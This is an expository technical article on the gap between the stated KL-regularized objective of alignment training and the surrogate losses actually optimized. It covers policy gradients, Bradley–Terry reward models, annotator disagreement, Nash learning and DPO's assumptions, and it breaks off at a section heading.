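# The gap between the stated objective and the surrogate actually optimized in alignment training

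## What is alignment training meant to optimize, and what is computed instead?

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that has already learned from a large body of text so that its answers become more helpful, more reliable or less harmful. It is part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after that first stage. The aims vary, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of the field, lists preference quality, reliable reasoning, lower harmfulness and efficiency among them. Developers nevertheless state the aim of most methods as a single formula, which is to maximize a reward that stands for human preferences while keeping the model close to its starting point. Nobody can compute that formula exactly for a language model, so training software computes a replacement from samples and simplifying assumptions and uses it to update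 the model. Some replacements lead to the model that the formula describes, but others produce a different model, at times without the developers noticing.

### The stated objective

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response y is complete. The probability of the whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they do, such a rule for choosing is called a policy. Here π denotes the policy being trained, and θ denotes its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

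A reward r(x, y) is a number attached to a finished response. For a mathematics problem a short program can supply it by checking the answer. No such program exists for tact or clarity, so developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. On these pairs they train a reward model, a second network that gives a response a score, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the probability of a preference as a logistic function of the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual order of work: fine-tune the model on good demonstrations, sample pairs of answers from it for people to compare, fit the reward model, then train the policy against the reward model's scores. That last step has the objective

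J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

E denotes an average over prompts and over the responses that π produces. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and the positive number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response.

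With the penalty, the objective has exactly one solution, provided that the policy can take any shape:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Write both terms of J as one average over π, pull the reward inside the logarithm, and for each prompt the objective becomes

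J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. So any policy's score is the best attainable score minus β times its divergence from π*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls π* an exponential tilt. The name fits because the reward only reweights responses that the reference policy can already produce. A response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward.

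A small β can tilt the optimal policy steeply toward the response with the higher reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, with rewards 1 and 0, and π_ref gives each a probability of one half. If β = 0.1, the two weights are exp(10), about 22,026, and exp(0), which is 1, so the optimal policy produces B with probability 1/22,027, or about 0.000045. With β = 1, it would still produce B 27% of the time. The policy is nearly certain to produce A at β = 0.1 because moving all the way from an even split to A raises the expected reward by 0.5, while the divergence rises by only log 2, about 0.69, which adds a penalty of 0.07.

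### Why nobody computes it directly

Z(x) is easy to compute when there are only two possible responses, but for a language model it is a sum over every token sequence up to the maximum length. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives the number of sequences as V^T, for a vocabulary of V tokens and a length limit of T. A vocabulary of 100,000 and a limit of only 100 tokens give 10^500 sequences. The expected reward and the KL divergence are sums over the same set. The formula for π* is therefore of little direct use, and training has to approach π* by small changes to θ, each in a direction that raises J.

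Another obstacle to finding that direction is that, as Rafailov and colleagues write, the objective is not differentiable because language is discrete. More precisely, the expected reward is a smooth function of θ, but the reward of a sampled response is not. Suppose software produces response A, which earns a reward of 1, whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below π(A), and otherwise produces a response that earns 0. If π(A) rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the response and its reward stay the same for 99 random numbers in 100, and for the remaining one the reward jumps from 0 to 1. The derivative of any single outcome is zero except at the jump, where it does not exist, so averaging these derivatives gives zero even though the expected reward is rising. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) states that differentiating along a sampled path is valid only if the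 outcome varies continuously with the parameters.

The way round is an old identity, the score-function estimator, which reinforcement learning knows as REINFORCE. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace the methods now in use for language models back to it. Since the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, ∇π = π · ∇log π, and so

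∇E[r] = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)].

The sum over all responses has become an average over responses drawn from the policy, and a handful of samples can estimate it. The software needs the derivative of the log-probability, which it can compute token by token, but it needs only the value of the reward, not its derivative.

A companion identity does much of the work in what follows. Set r = 1 everywhere, and the same steps give

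E[∇log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because probabilities always add up to one. The expected gradient of the log-probability is zero. Subtracting a constant b from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient as it was, and a well-chosen b, known as a baseline, makes the estimate much less noisy. In the two-response example let π(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) with θ = 0. The derivative of log π is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Multiplied by the rewards, a draw of A contributes 0.5 and a draw of B contributes nothing, with a mean of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5 both draws contribute exactly 0.25. The reward minus such a baseline is the simplest form of what practitioners call an advantage.

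The identity also settles the penalty. Because π occurs in the KL divergence both as the source of the samples and inside the logarithm, differentiating it yields two terms, and the one from inside the logarithm is E[∇log π], which vanishes. The exact gradient of the whole objective is

∇J = E[(r − β · log(π/π_ref)) · ∇log π].

### The chain of substitutions

Between what people want and a changed parameter lie four replacements, each with its own ways of going wrong.

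| Replacement | What stands in for what | Approximations that enter here |
|---|---|---|
| Intention → stated objective | A reward for human judgment | One score per response, fitted to comparisons |
| Stated objective → surrogate loss | A computable expression for J | Preference pairs in place of fresh samples; per-token terms in place of whole answers; group normalization and length averaging; bounds in place of an answer's probability |
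| Surrogate loss → estimated gradient | A few samples for an average over all responses | Sampled estimates of the KL divergence; small groups of responses |
| Estimated gradient → parameter update | A finite step for an infinitesimal one | Step size; reuse of samples from an older policy |

Authors use the word "surrogate" for substitutions in different rows. *How to post-train on a surrogate* uses it for one in the first row, where a cheap reward, such as the verdict of a language model acting as judge, replaces expensive expert judgment. Here it refers to the loss or update rule in the second row. The two kinds of error respond differently to more computing power. If developers had enough to sum over every response, they could optimize J itself, and the errors in the lower three rows would disappear. An error in the reward would remain, and exact optimization might well make it worse.

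Raheja and Pochhi count two approximations in standard training from human feedback. It converts pairwise preferences into separate scores, and it applies the reward model to responses unlike those the model learned from. Both approximations belong to the first row, and the count leaves out those in the rows below. For these later rows, *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives the update as θ_new = θ + η · ∇J, where η is a small learning rate, and notes that in practice algorithms such as PPO, GRPO and RLOO approximate the expectation and the gradient. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how far each update can go, while GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compare several responses to the same prompt. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, says that researchers often conflate the objective a group-based method optimizes on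 average with the update that a finite group of responses produces.

An experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* illustrates the distinction. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a film quotation, rewarding answers that contained it and penalizing length. Qwen2-7B, which initially gave the quotation with a probability of about 3.5%, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. With β = 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0, the closed-form optimum raises the probability of a response from 0.5% to about 99%. The objective therefore had a good solution, and the gradient formula was correct on average, but too few samples earned the reward for the model to learn from them. The two models also differ in size, so the starting probability may not fully explain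 the result. Clay and colleagues report that a denser reward, which gives partial credit for near misses, can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. Such a reward changes the stated objective to make its gradient easier to estimate.

The last row also has a problem because large training systems generate responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. When they do, the samples come from a slightly different policy than the gradient formula assumes.

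### Three ways for a surrogate to be right

To say that a surrogate is correct can mean any of three things:

- Same value: at the current policy, the surrogate equals the objective, at least on average over samples.
- Same gradient: at the current policy, the surrogate's derivative with respect to θ equals that of the objective, so a very small step has the same effect.
- Same optimum: the policy that maximizes the surrogate also maximizes the objective.

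A surrogate can match an objective's value at the current parameter, its slope there, or the location of its maximum without matching the other two. For example, if the objective is −(θ − 1)² and the current parameter is θ = 0, the value is −1, the slope is 2, and the maximum is at θ = 1. The surrogate −1 − θ² has the right value at θ = 0, but its slope there is zero and its maximum is at 0. The surrogate 2θ has the right slope, but its value at θ = 0 is 0 and it has no maximum. The surrogate −5(θ − 1)² has its maximum in the right place, but at θ = 0 its value is −5 and its slope is 10.

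Two functions that are equal at every θ have the same gradient, but this seldom helps in training code, because automatic differentiation, the routine that computes gradients, treats the samples already drawn as fixed and ignores their dependence on θ. For example, the simplest estimate of the KL divergence is log(π/π_ref) for a sampled response. Its average is correct at every policy, but its derivative is ∇log π, which averages to zero. A developer who puts this estimate into the loss and differentiates it therefore adds noise and no penalty. Tang and Munos show this, and they also show that a different estimate has the correct gradient even though its average value is wrong.

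The basic policy-gradient loss, −r · log π averaged over samples, has the right gradient, but OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a course on reinforcement learning, warns that it is not a loss in the usual sense, because its data depend on the parameters and its value does not measure performance. In an extreme case, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that the GRPO loss, without the KL penalty and the averaging over length, is always zero when evaluated on responses from the current policy, because the advantages in each group sum to zero. The gradient is not zero, and following it improves a definite function of the success rate. A flat loss curve in such a run is therefore not evidence that learning has stopped.

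A surrogate can match the objective's gradient at the current policy and still approximate the objective poorly after a large policy change. *Dynamical System Optimization* (2025) constructs a surrogate with exactly the gradient of its objective and notes that it would be a very poor approximation of that objective globally. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that a sufficiently small step that improves the surrogate from which PPO's is derived also improves the true objective, but that the matching gradient doesn't determine how large a step is safe. For language models, Qi and colleagues derive the exact discrepancy. Their surrogate adds up the relative changes in the token probabilities, while the probability of the whole answer changes by the product of the token probability ratios. If a new policy makes each token of a 100-token answer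 1% more likely, the answer becomes 2.7 times as likely, since 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7, but the sum gives a factor of 2. The discrepancy is zero for a one-token answer, and the worst-case bound that Qi and colleagues prove grows roughly with the square of the answer's length.

Agreement at the optimum has a different weakness, since two objectives that share an optimum can have different optima once another term is added to both. Tang and Munos examine a popular KL estimate whose derivative, on average, pulls the policy toward π_ref, as the intended penalty does. The estimate and the penalty have the same solution when minimized alone but lead to different policies when combined with a reward. A shared optimum also doesn't determine what happens during optimization. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, derives its loss from the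 formula for π*. Raheja and Pochhi note that its KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during the optimization.

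## What does a single reward score assume about human comparisons?

The reward in the stated objective is a number, but the people who label preference pairs supply only choices. A separate reward model and direct preference optimization (DPO) both turn choices into numbers with the same assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. Under this model, the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ for the prompt x is

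P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a score difference of 0 into a preference probability P of 50%, a difference of 1 into 73.1%, a difference of 2 into 88.1% and a difference of 5 into 99.3%. The score difference is therefore the log-odds of the preference, log(P/(1 − P)).

Training fits the scores by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the labelled pairs, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. A pair's loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. DPO minimizes the same expression with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of r, so the limits described below apply to it too.

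The formula assumes that each response has one score, regardless of who judges it or what it is compared with. It also assumes that only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities. This doesn't change the optimal policy π* either, because Z(x) absorbs the constant. Finally, the formula assumes that the same fixed curve converts score differences into probabilities for every pair, prompt and annotator.

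*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from one set of assumptions about annotators. The derivation assumes that every response has a true utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the larger total. It also assumes that the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is Thurstone's model, which has a slightly different curve. All randomness in this derivation comes from which annotator answers, so disagreement between people counts as noise around a shared utility.

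### The triangle condition

Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.731, and B to C with the same probability. Both log-odds are 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model A's score is 2 higher than C's, and annotators must prefer A to C with probability 0.881. If the true probability is 0.75, its log-odds are only 1.10, and no three scores can reproduce all three probabilities, even though the preferences are transitive, with A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C.

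Figures like these can arise without any inconsistent annotators. If half of the annotators judge carefully, with scores of 6.4, 3.2 and 0 for A, B and C, that half prefers A to B with probability 0.961 and A to C with probability 0.998. If the other half choose at random, the whole group prefers A to B with probability 0.73, B to C with 0.73 and A to C with 0.75. The group's preferences don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, even though each annotator follows one exactly (those who choose at random have equal scores for everything).

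The exact requirement appears in work by Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Write f(A, B) for the log-odds that annotators prefer A to B. A Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if, for every three responses to a prompt,

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0.

If f is a difference of scores, the condition holds because score differences around a triangle sum to zero. Conversely, if the condition holds, we can pick any response y₀ and define the score of each response y as f(y, y₀). Applying the condition to y, y′ and y₀ then shows that f(y, y′) is the score of y minus the score of y′. In the example above, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.10 = 0.90.

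A weaker requirement is that the response most people prefer in each pair has the higher score. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a reward that respects every majority preference exists exactly when those preferences are transitive. Three people are enough to break transitivity. If one person ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, and its triangle sum is 3 log 2, about 2.08. Every cycle violates the triangle condition, but so does the transitive example with the figure of 0.75.

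A larger network cannot repair the violation, because a reward model of any size assigns one number to each response, and differences between such numbers always sum to zero around any triangle of responses. Wills and colleagues define excess loss as the amount by which the best available score does worse than a predictor that can assign any probability to any pair. They measure misfit by the triangle-curl, the average squared triangle sum over random triples of responses. One part of the upper bound on the excess loss reflects how closely the network can approximate the best score, and a larger network can shrink that part towards zero. The remaining part is 1/24 of the triangle-curl, whatever the network's size. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl.

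In the example, with A, B and C sampled independently and equally often and δ = 0.19, the bounds on the excess loss are 0.001 and 0.0075. The exact excess is 0.0059, in a total loss of about 0.62. A developer would hardly notice this on a loss curve. The condition is also hard to check directly, because that requires repeated comparisons among three responses to the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues point out that a typical response appears in only one comparison. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of the triangle-curl to future work.

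Whether a single score fits the comparisons also depends on how developers assemble the pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model holds whenever the chosen response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋. The score is then log(p₊/p₋). Pukdee and colleagues warn about pairs in which someone produced the chosen response by editing the rejected one, since the two are far from independent. The condition can also hold for reasons that have little to do with human judgment. If developers take every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected response from a weak one, the data fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the score measures how much likelier the strong model is to write a given text.

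### What the fit finds when the model is wrong

Training on preferences that violate the triangle condition still produces a score. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the predicted one. Each pair is weighted by how often annotators compared it. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, mostly as measured on the pairs compared often.

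To test this, they altered a set of synthetic preferences over 16 items so that the model could no longer fit them exactly, but its closest fit stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did on the unaltered data. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell only from 0.10 to 0.07, compared with 0.07 to 0.03 on the unaltered data. More data brought the scores closer to the best fit but could not reduce the gap between the best fit and the altered preferences.

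Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, derive what the fit preserves. Suppose both responses in each comparison come independently from a distribution q. At the best fit the derivative of the loss with respect to every score is zero, and this gives, for each response z,

Σ q(y) · P(z ≻ y) = Σ q(y) · σ(r(z) − r(y)).

The left side is the true average win rate of z against the sampled responses, and the right side is the average win rate that the scores predict. The fit reproduces these averages exactly, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. But the averages depend on q, so the scores do too. Munos and colleagues prove that if the best Bradley–Terry model does not match every preference exactly, some other sampling distribution over the same responses gives a best fit with different score differences. When the model holds exactly, the score differences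 do not depend on q.

The example with the figure of 0.75 shows how far the scores can move when the sampling changes but the annotators' preferences don't. With A, B and C sampled equally often, the best scores are 0.72, 0 and −0.72. They predict 0.673 for A over B and for B over C (the true value is 0.731), and 0.808 for A over C (the true value is 0.75). If B is almost never sampled, A's lead over C shrinks from 1.44 to about 1.10. If nearly all sampled responses are B, it grows to 2.

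These shifts affect the optimal policy because it contains exp(r/β). With β = 1, a lead of 1.10 multiplies the odds of producing A rather than C by 3, relative to the reference policy, and a lead of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. With β = 0.1, the same leads multiply the odds by about 59,000 and 485 million. Sampling also changes during a project when developers collect new comparisons after each round of training, because those comparisons come from a new policy. Munos and colleagues conclude that a reward model from one round no longer suits the next and must be completely relearned.

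The choice of pairs matters even when the model holds, because some sets of pairs determine the scores more firmly than others. Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity called connectivity, which is low when two quite different scores make nearly the same predictions on the training pairs. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following set. The model trained on SHP had the smallest average score differences but by far the highest connectivity, and it reached 78.4% accuracy. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety, had larger score differences but low connectivity, and reached 74.0% and 74.8%. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2%. The four datasets also differ in subject matter, so these results can't isolate the effect of connectivity. The test labels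 also came from another reward model.

### When people disagree

The derivation by Sun and colleagues treats disagreement as noise around a shared utility. But people may want different things, and with different intensity. Suppose that 30% of annotators score response A 5 points above response B, while the other 70% score B 1 point above A. The smaller group chooses A 99.3% of the time and the larger group 26.9%, so annotators choose A in 48.6% of comparisons overall. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons therefore scores B 0.055 points above A, even though A's average score across annotators is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 points higher.

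This happens because the logistic curve flattens. Raising a score difference from 1 to 5 adds 26 percentage points to the probability of preferring the higher-scored response, but raising it from 5 to 50 adds less than 1. If the smaller group makes up 30% of annotators, it cannot make A score higher than B, however strong its preference. At 32% it can, even though 68% of people still prefer B, so the pooled fit follows neither majority rule nor the average. The loss does not reveal this, because two responses involve no three-way consistency constraints and a single score difference fits the pooled comparisons exactly. The effect on the policy can still be large. In the 30% case, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy produces A 37% of the time under the pooled score and 99.97% of the time under the average score.

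Someone who thinks each person's vote should count equally, however strong the preference behind it, may accept ranking B first. The average is the better standard only if one person's 5 points and another person's 1 point are measured in the same unit.

With more than two responses, the pooled fit ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders options by the share of their pairwise contests they win. This follows from the equation for average win rates. Its right side depends on z only through r(z) and increases with r(z), so a response with a higher average win rate always has a higher score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) credits this observation to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). As the KL penalty weakens, training moves all of the policy's probability to the Borda winner.

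Gölz and colleagues study how much this lowers average satisfaction. In their model, each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(b · (u(y) − u(y′))), where a larger b means more decisive choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over populations. The two-group example fits this model with b = 5. Response A has an average utility of 0.30 and B has 0.14, so settling on B reduces average utility by a factor of 2.1.

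For large b, and with unlimited comparisons, their results are roughly as follows.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on divergence from π_ref | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each person labels one pair | at least b/2 | at least b/2 |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning, or DPO | between b and b²/4 | at least exponential in b |
| Nash methods (described below) | b/2 | b/2 |

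The floor of b/2 exists because the comparisons contain too little information. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small group values one response highly, a large group values all the others slightly, and every pairwise comparison splits evenly. The labels are then fair coin flips, so they can't identify the response with the highest average utility. For b = 5, the exact floor is 2.5.

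The exponential entry comes from a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the policy can produce. A numerical version of the construction takes b = 10. For 90% of people, C has utility 1, A has 0.2 and B has 0. For the other 10%, B has utility 1 and the others have 0. People prefer A to B 79% of the time, but B wins 10% of its comparisons with C, while A wins 5%. When annotators see all three equally often, the pooled fit ranks A above B. Once C makes up more than about 85% of the sampled responses, the comparisons with C dominate the averages and the fit ranks B above A. If the reference policy almost never produces C, a tight limit on the divergence leaves only A and B as realistic choices, and training favours B even though its average utility is 0.10 and A's is 0.18.

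These are worst cases, and a given group of users may lose much less. The exponential bound also applies only when annotators compare responses from a distribution very unlike π_ref. When responses are sampled from π_ref, as is common, Gölz and colleagues have only the lower bound of about b and do not determine the exact value. But if the two responses in a pair depend on each other, the distortion of a fitted reward can grow without limit even for a fixed b.

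Giving a reward model a richer internal representation of the responses does not always help it fit human comparisons. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss exactly into the information lost when the representation gives different responses the same features, and the loss from fitting a single score to the preferences that remain distinguishable. They prove that richer features reduce a lower bound on the information loss but raise a lower bound on the fitting loss, because finer distinctions reveal more Condorcet cycles. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and preferences between chatbot answers, adding features lowered the information loss and raised the fitting loss, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

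That last finding needs qualification. If the richer features include the poorer ones, a reward model can ignore the additions, so the lowest attainable total loss cannot rise. The paper's three-response example confirms this. With pooled preferences of 2/3 around a cycle, the best score is the same for all three responses, and the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison of different responses, whether the features separate all three or merge two of them. The decomposition attributes all of this loss to lost information when two responses are merged, and to a cost of fitting when all three are separated. An intermediate minimum must come from something else, such as incomplete optimization or the limits that the theorem places on the scores. The decomposition does show that better features cannot remove disagreement that a single score cannot express.

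### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that a reward model doesn't need correct probabilities. If it ranks responses in the same order as the true utility, a property they call order consistency, then its score is an increasing function of that utility, and the highest-scoring response is also the best. Because order consistency is a weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry model, they also propose a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict from one response alone whether it won its comparison, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

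The reply is sufficient when only the order of the answers matters. This is the case for a system that generates 16 answers and returns the one with the highest score, and for a policy that can put all its probability on a single best answer without a penalty. In the 0.75 example, the fitted scores get every probability wrong but rank A, B and C correctly, so choosing the top answer works.

The stated objective depends on more than the order of the scores, because it averages rewards and weighs them against a divergence. Doubling every score preserves the order but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Stretching only the top of the scale moves probability towards the highest-scoring answers and can change which of two policies has the higher expected reward. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Three responses have scores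 of 0, log 9 and log 2, and a constraint forces the policy to produce the first twice as often as the second. The highest expected score, 0.73, comes from mixing the first two and never producing the third, which scores about 0.69. Yet people would prefer the third response to an answer from that mixture in 50 cases out of 99. A strong KL penalty can act as a constraint of this kind.

Order consistency also presupposes an order to preserve. Sun and colleagues assume that one true utility exists, but no utility agrees with every majority in a population with a Condorcet cycle. Their classifier does not avoid the problem, because the probability that a response wins a random comparison is its average win rate. This is again the Borda count, which depends on what annotators saw. Their guarantee also covers only models that agree with more than 85% of the labels. In the paper's own Gaussian example,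 annotators label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, so even a model that ranked every pair by the true utility would not meet that threshold.

### Preference models and Nash methods

The alternative to a single score is a general preference model, which reads both responses together and estimates P(y ≻ y′ | x) directly. It can represent cycles and any other violation of the triangle condition. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its estimate for a pair does not depend on how often annotators compared that pair, though Munos and colleagues note that it does with finite data.

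Without a score to maximize, training needs a different objective. Munos and colleagues set up a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. Their target is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. To keep this policy close to the reference policy, they subtract β · KL(π‖π_ref) from each player's payoff, and they prove that the equilibrium is then unique.

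This changes the outcome when opinion is evenly divided. In one of their examples, three nearly equal groups each hold one strong preference, and the preferences form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes a fitted reward always gives the same response, and a tiny change in group sizes makes it switch to another. The equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time and shifts only slightly when the group sizes change. In the numerical example where the reference policy almost never produces C, a Nash method would also choose A over B, because it relies on the direct comparison between them. But it would not help the smaller group in the two-response example. People choose B in 51.4% of comparisons, so without a penalty the equilibrium always produces B. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash methods attain the smallest possible distortion, which is still about b/2.

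Finding the equilibrium takes more work than maximizing a reward. The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, trains the policy against an opponent that blends the current policy with π_ref. The update for a response y, compared with an opponent's response y′, follows

∇log π(y) · (P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))).

This is the policy gradient of the stated objective, with the preference probability replacing the reward and 1/2 as a baseline. Each step now needs a second generated response and a preference model that reads both responses. For exact updates on a small problem, the divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is proven to be at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps.

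Munos and colleagues tested the approach on text summarization, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. The best Nash-MD policy won 59.8% of comparisons against a policy trained on a conventional reward model. A policy trained against copies of itself won 48.9%, and one trained only against the fixed starting model won 14.8%. The researchers caution against using these results to rank the approach against conventional reward modeling, because the two used different learned models and the settings were not extensively tuned.

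A model that compares two answers can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined judge models that write a critique of both responses before choosing. Measured against human critiques, the rate of correct choices with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a smaller specialized judge. With only two verdicts to choose from, a guess is right half the time, so training that rewards the verdict alone also rewards many bad critiques.

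Nash-MD also introduces an approximation. The theory uses an opponent that blends two policies' probabilities for whole responses, but sampling from that blend would require a sum over all possible responses, which is also why Z(x) is impossible to compute. Munos and colleagues therefore blend the policies one token at a time. They note that this produces a different distribution over responses and leave the size of the difference to future work.

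## Does direct preference optimization reach the same policy as reinforcement learning?

The argument for DPO is that minimizing its single loss on preference pairs leads to π*, the same optimum that reinforcement learning on a fitted reward aims for. The proof is correct, but none of its three assumptions holds exactly in practice.

### From the closed-form optimum to a loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the optimal policy, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). One assumption enters here. The formula gives the optimum only if the policy class, the set of distributions that the network can produce under some setting of its parameters, contains every distribution. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

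r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Nobody can compute the last term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β · log(π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)).

At this point the derivation assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, which make the reward difference equal to the log-odds that people prefer y to y′. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of the unknown π* and fit it to the labelled pairs by minimizing

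L(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))], where r_θ(x, y) = β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The quantity r_θ is the policy's implied reward. The remaining assumption is that every relevant pair has enough data. With unlimited labels, the loss reaches its minimum when the implied reward difference equals the true one for every pair that annotators compared. If a chain of comparisons links all the responses to a prompt, this fixes every log-ratio up to a shared constant. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the constant is also fixed, and the policy is π*.

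DPO and reinforcement learning can still reach the same policy when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails. If preferences violate the triangle condition, a fully flexible reward model and a fully flexible policy still minimize the same loss on the same pairs. Both arrive at the scores that best fit those preferences, and reinforcement learning on those scores leads to the policy that DPO finds directly.

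DPO and reinforcement learning can reach different policies when the preference data lacks some comparisons. Suppose that π_ref produces A, B and C equally often, and that annotators compare only A and B, preferring A 73.1% of the time. With β = 1, any policy that makes π(A) 2.7 times π(B) minimizes the DPO loss, whether it almost never produces C or produces it 99% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the policy would sample C, receive a score for it and incur a KL penalty for producing it too often. The reward model would have to extrapolate its score for C, but for any given score the objective has a single optimum.

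Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem of this kind by Song and colleagues, which shows that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the responses of every policy that training might reach, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the optimal policy's responses. Song and colleagues also proposed a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples. This penalty would rule out the policy that nearly always produces C.

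### When the policy cannot express the reward

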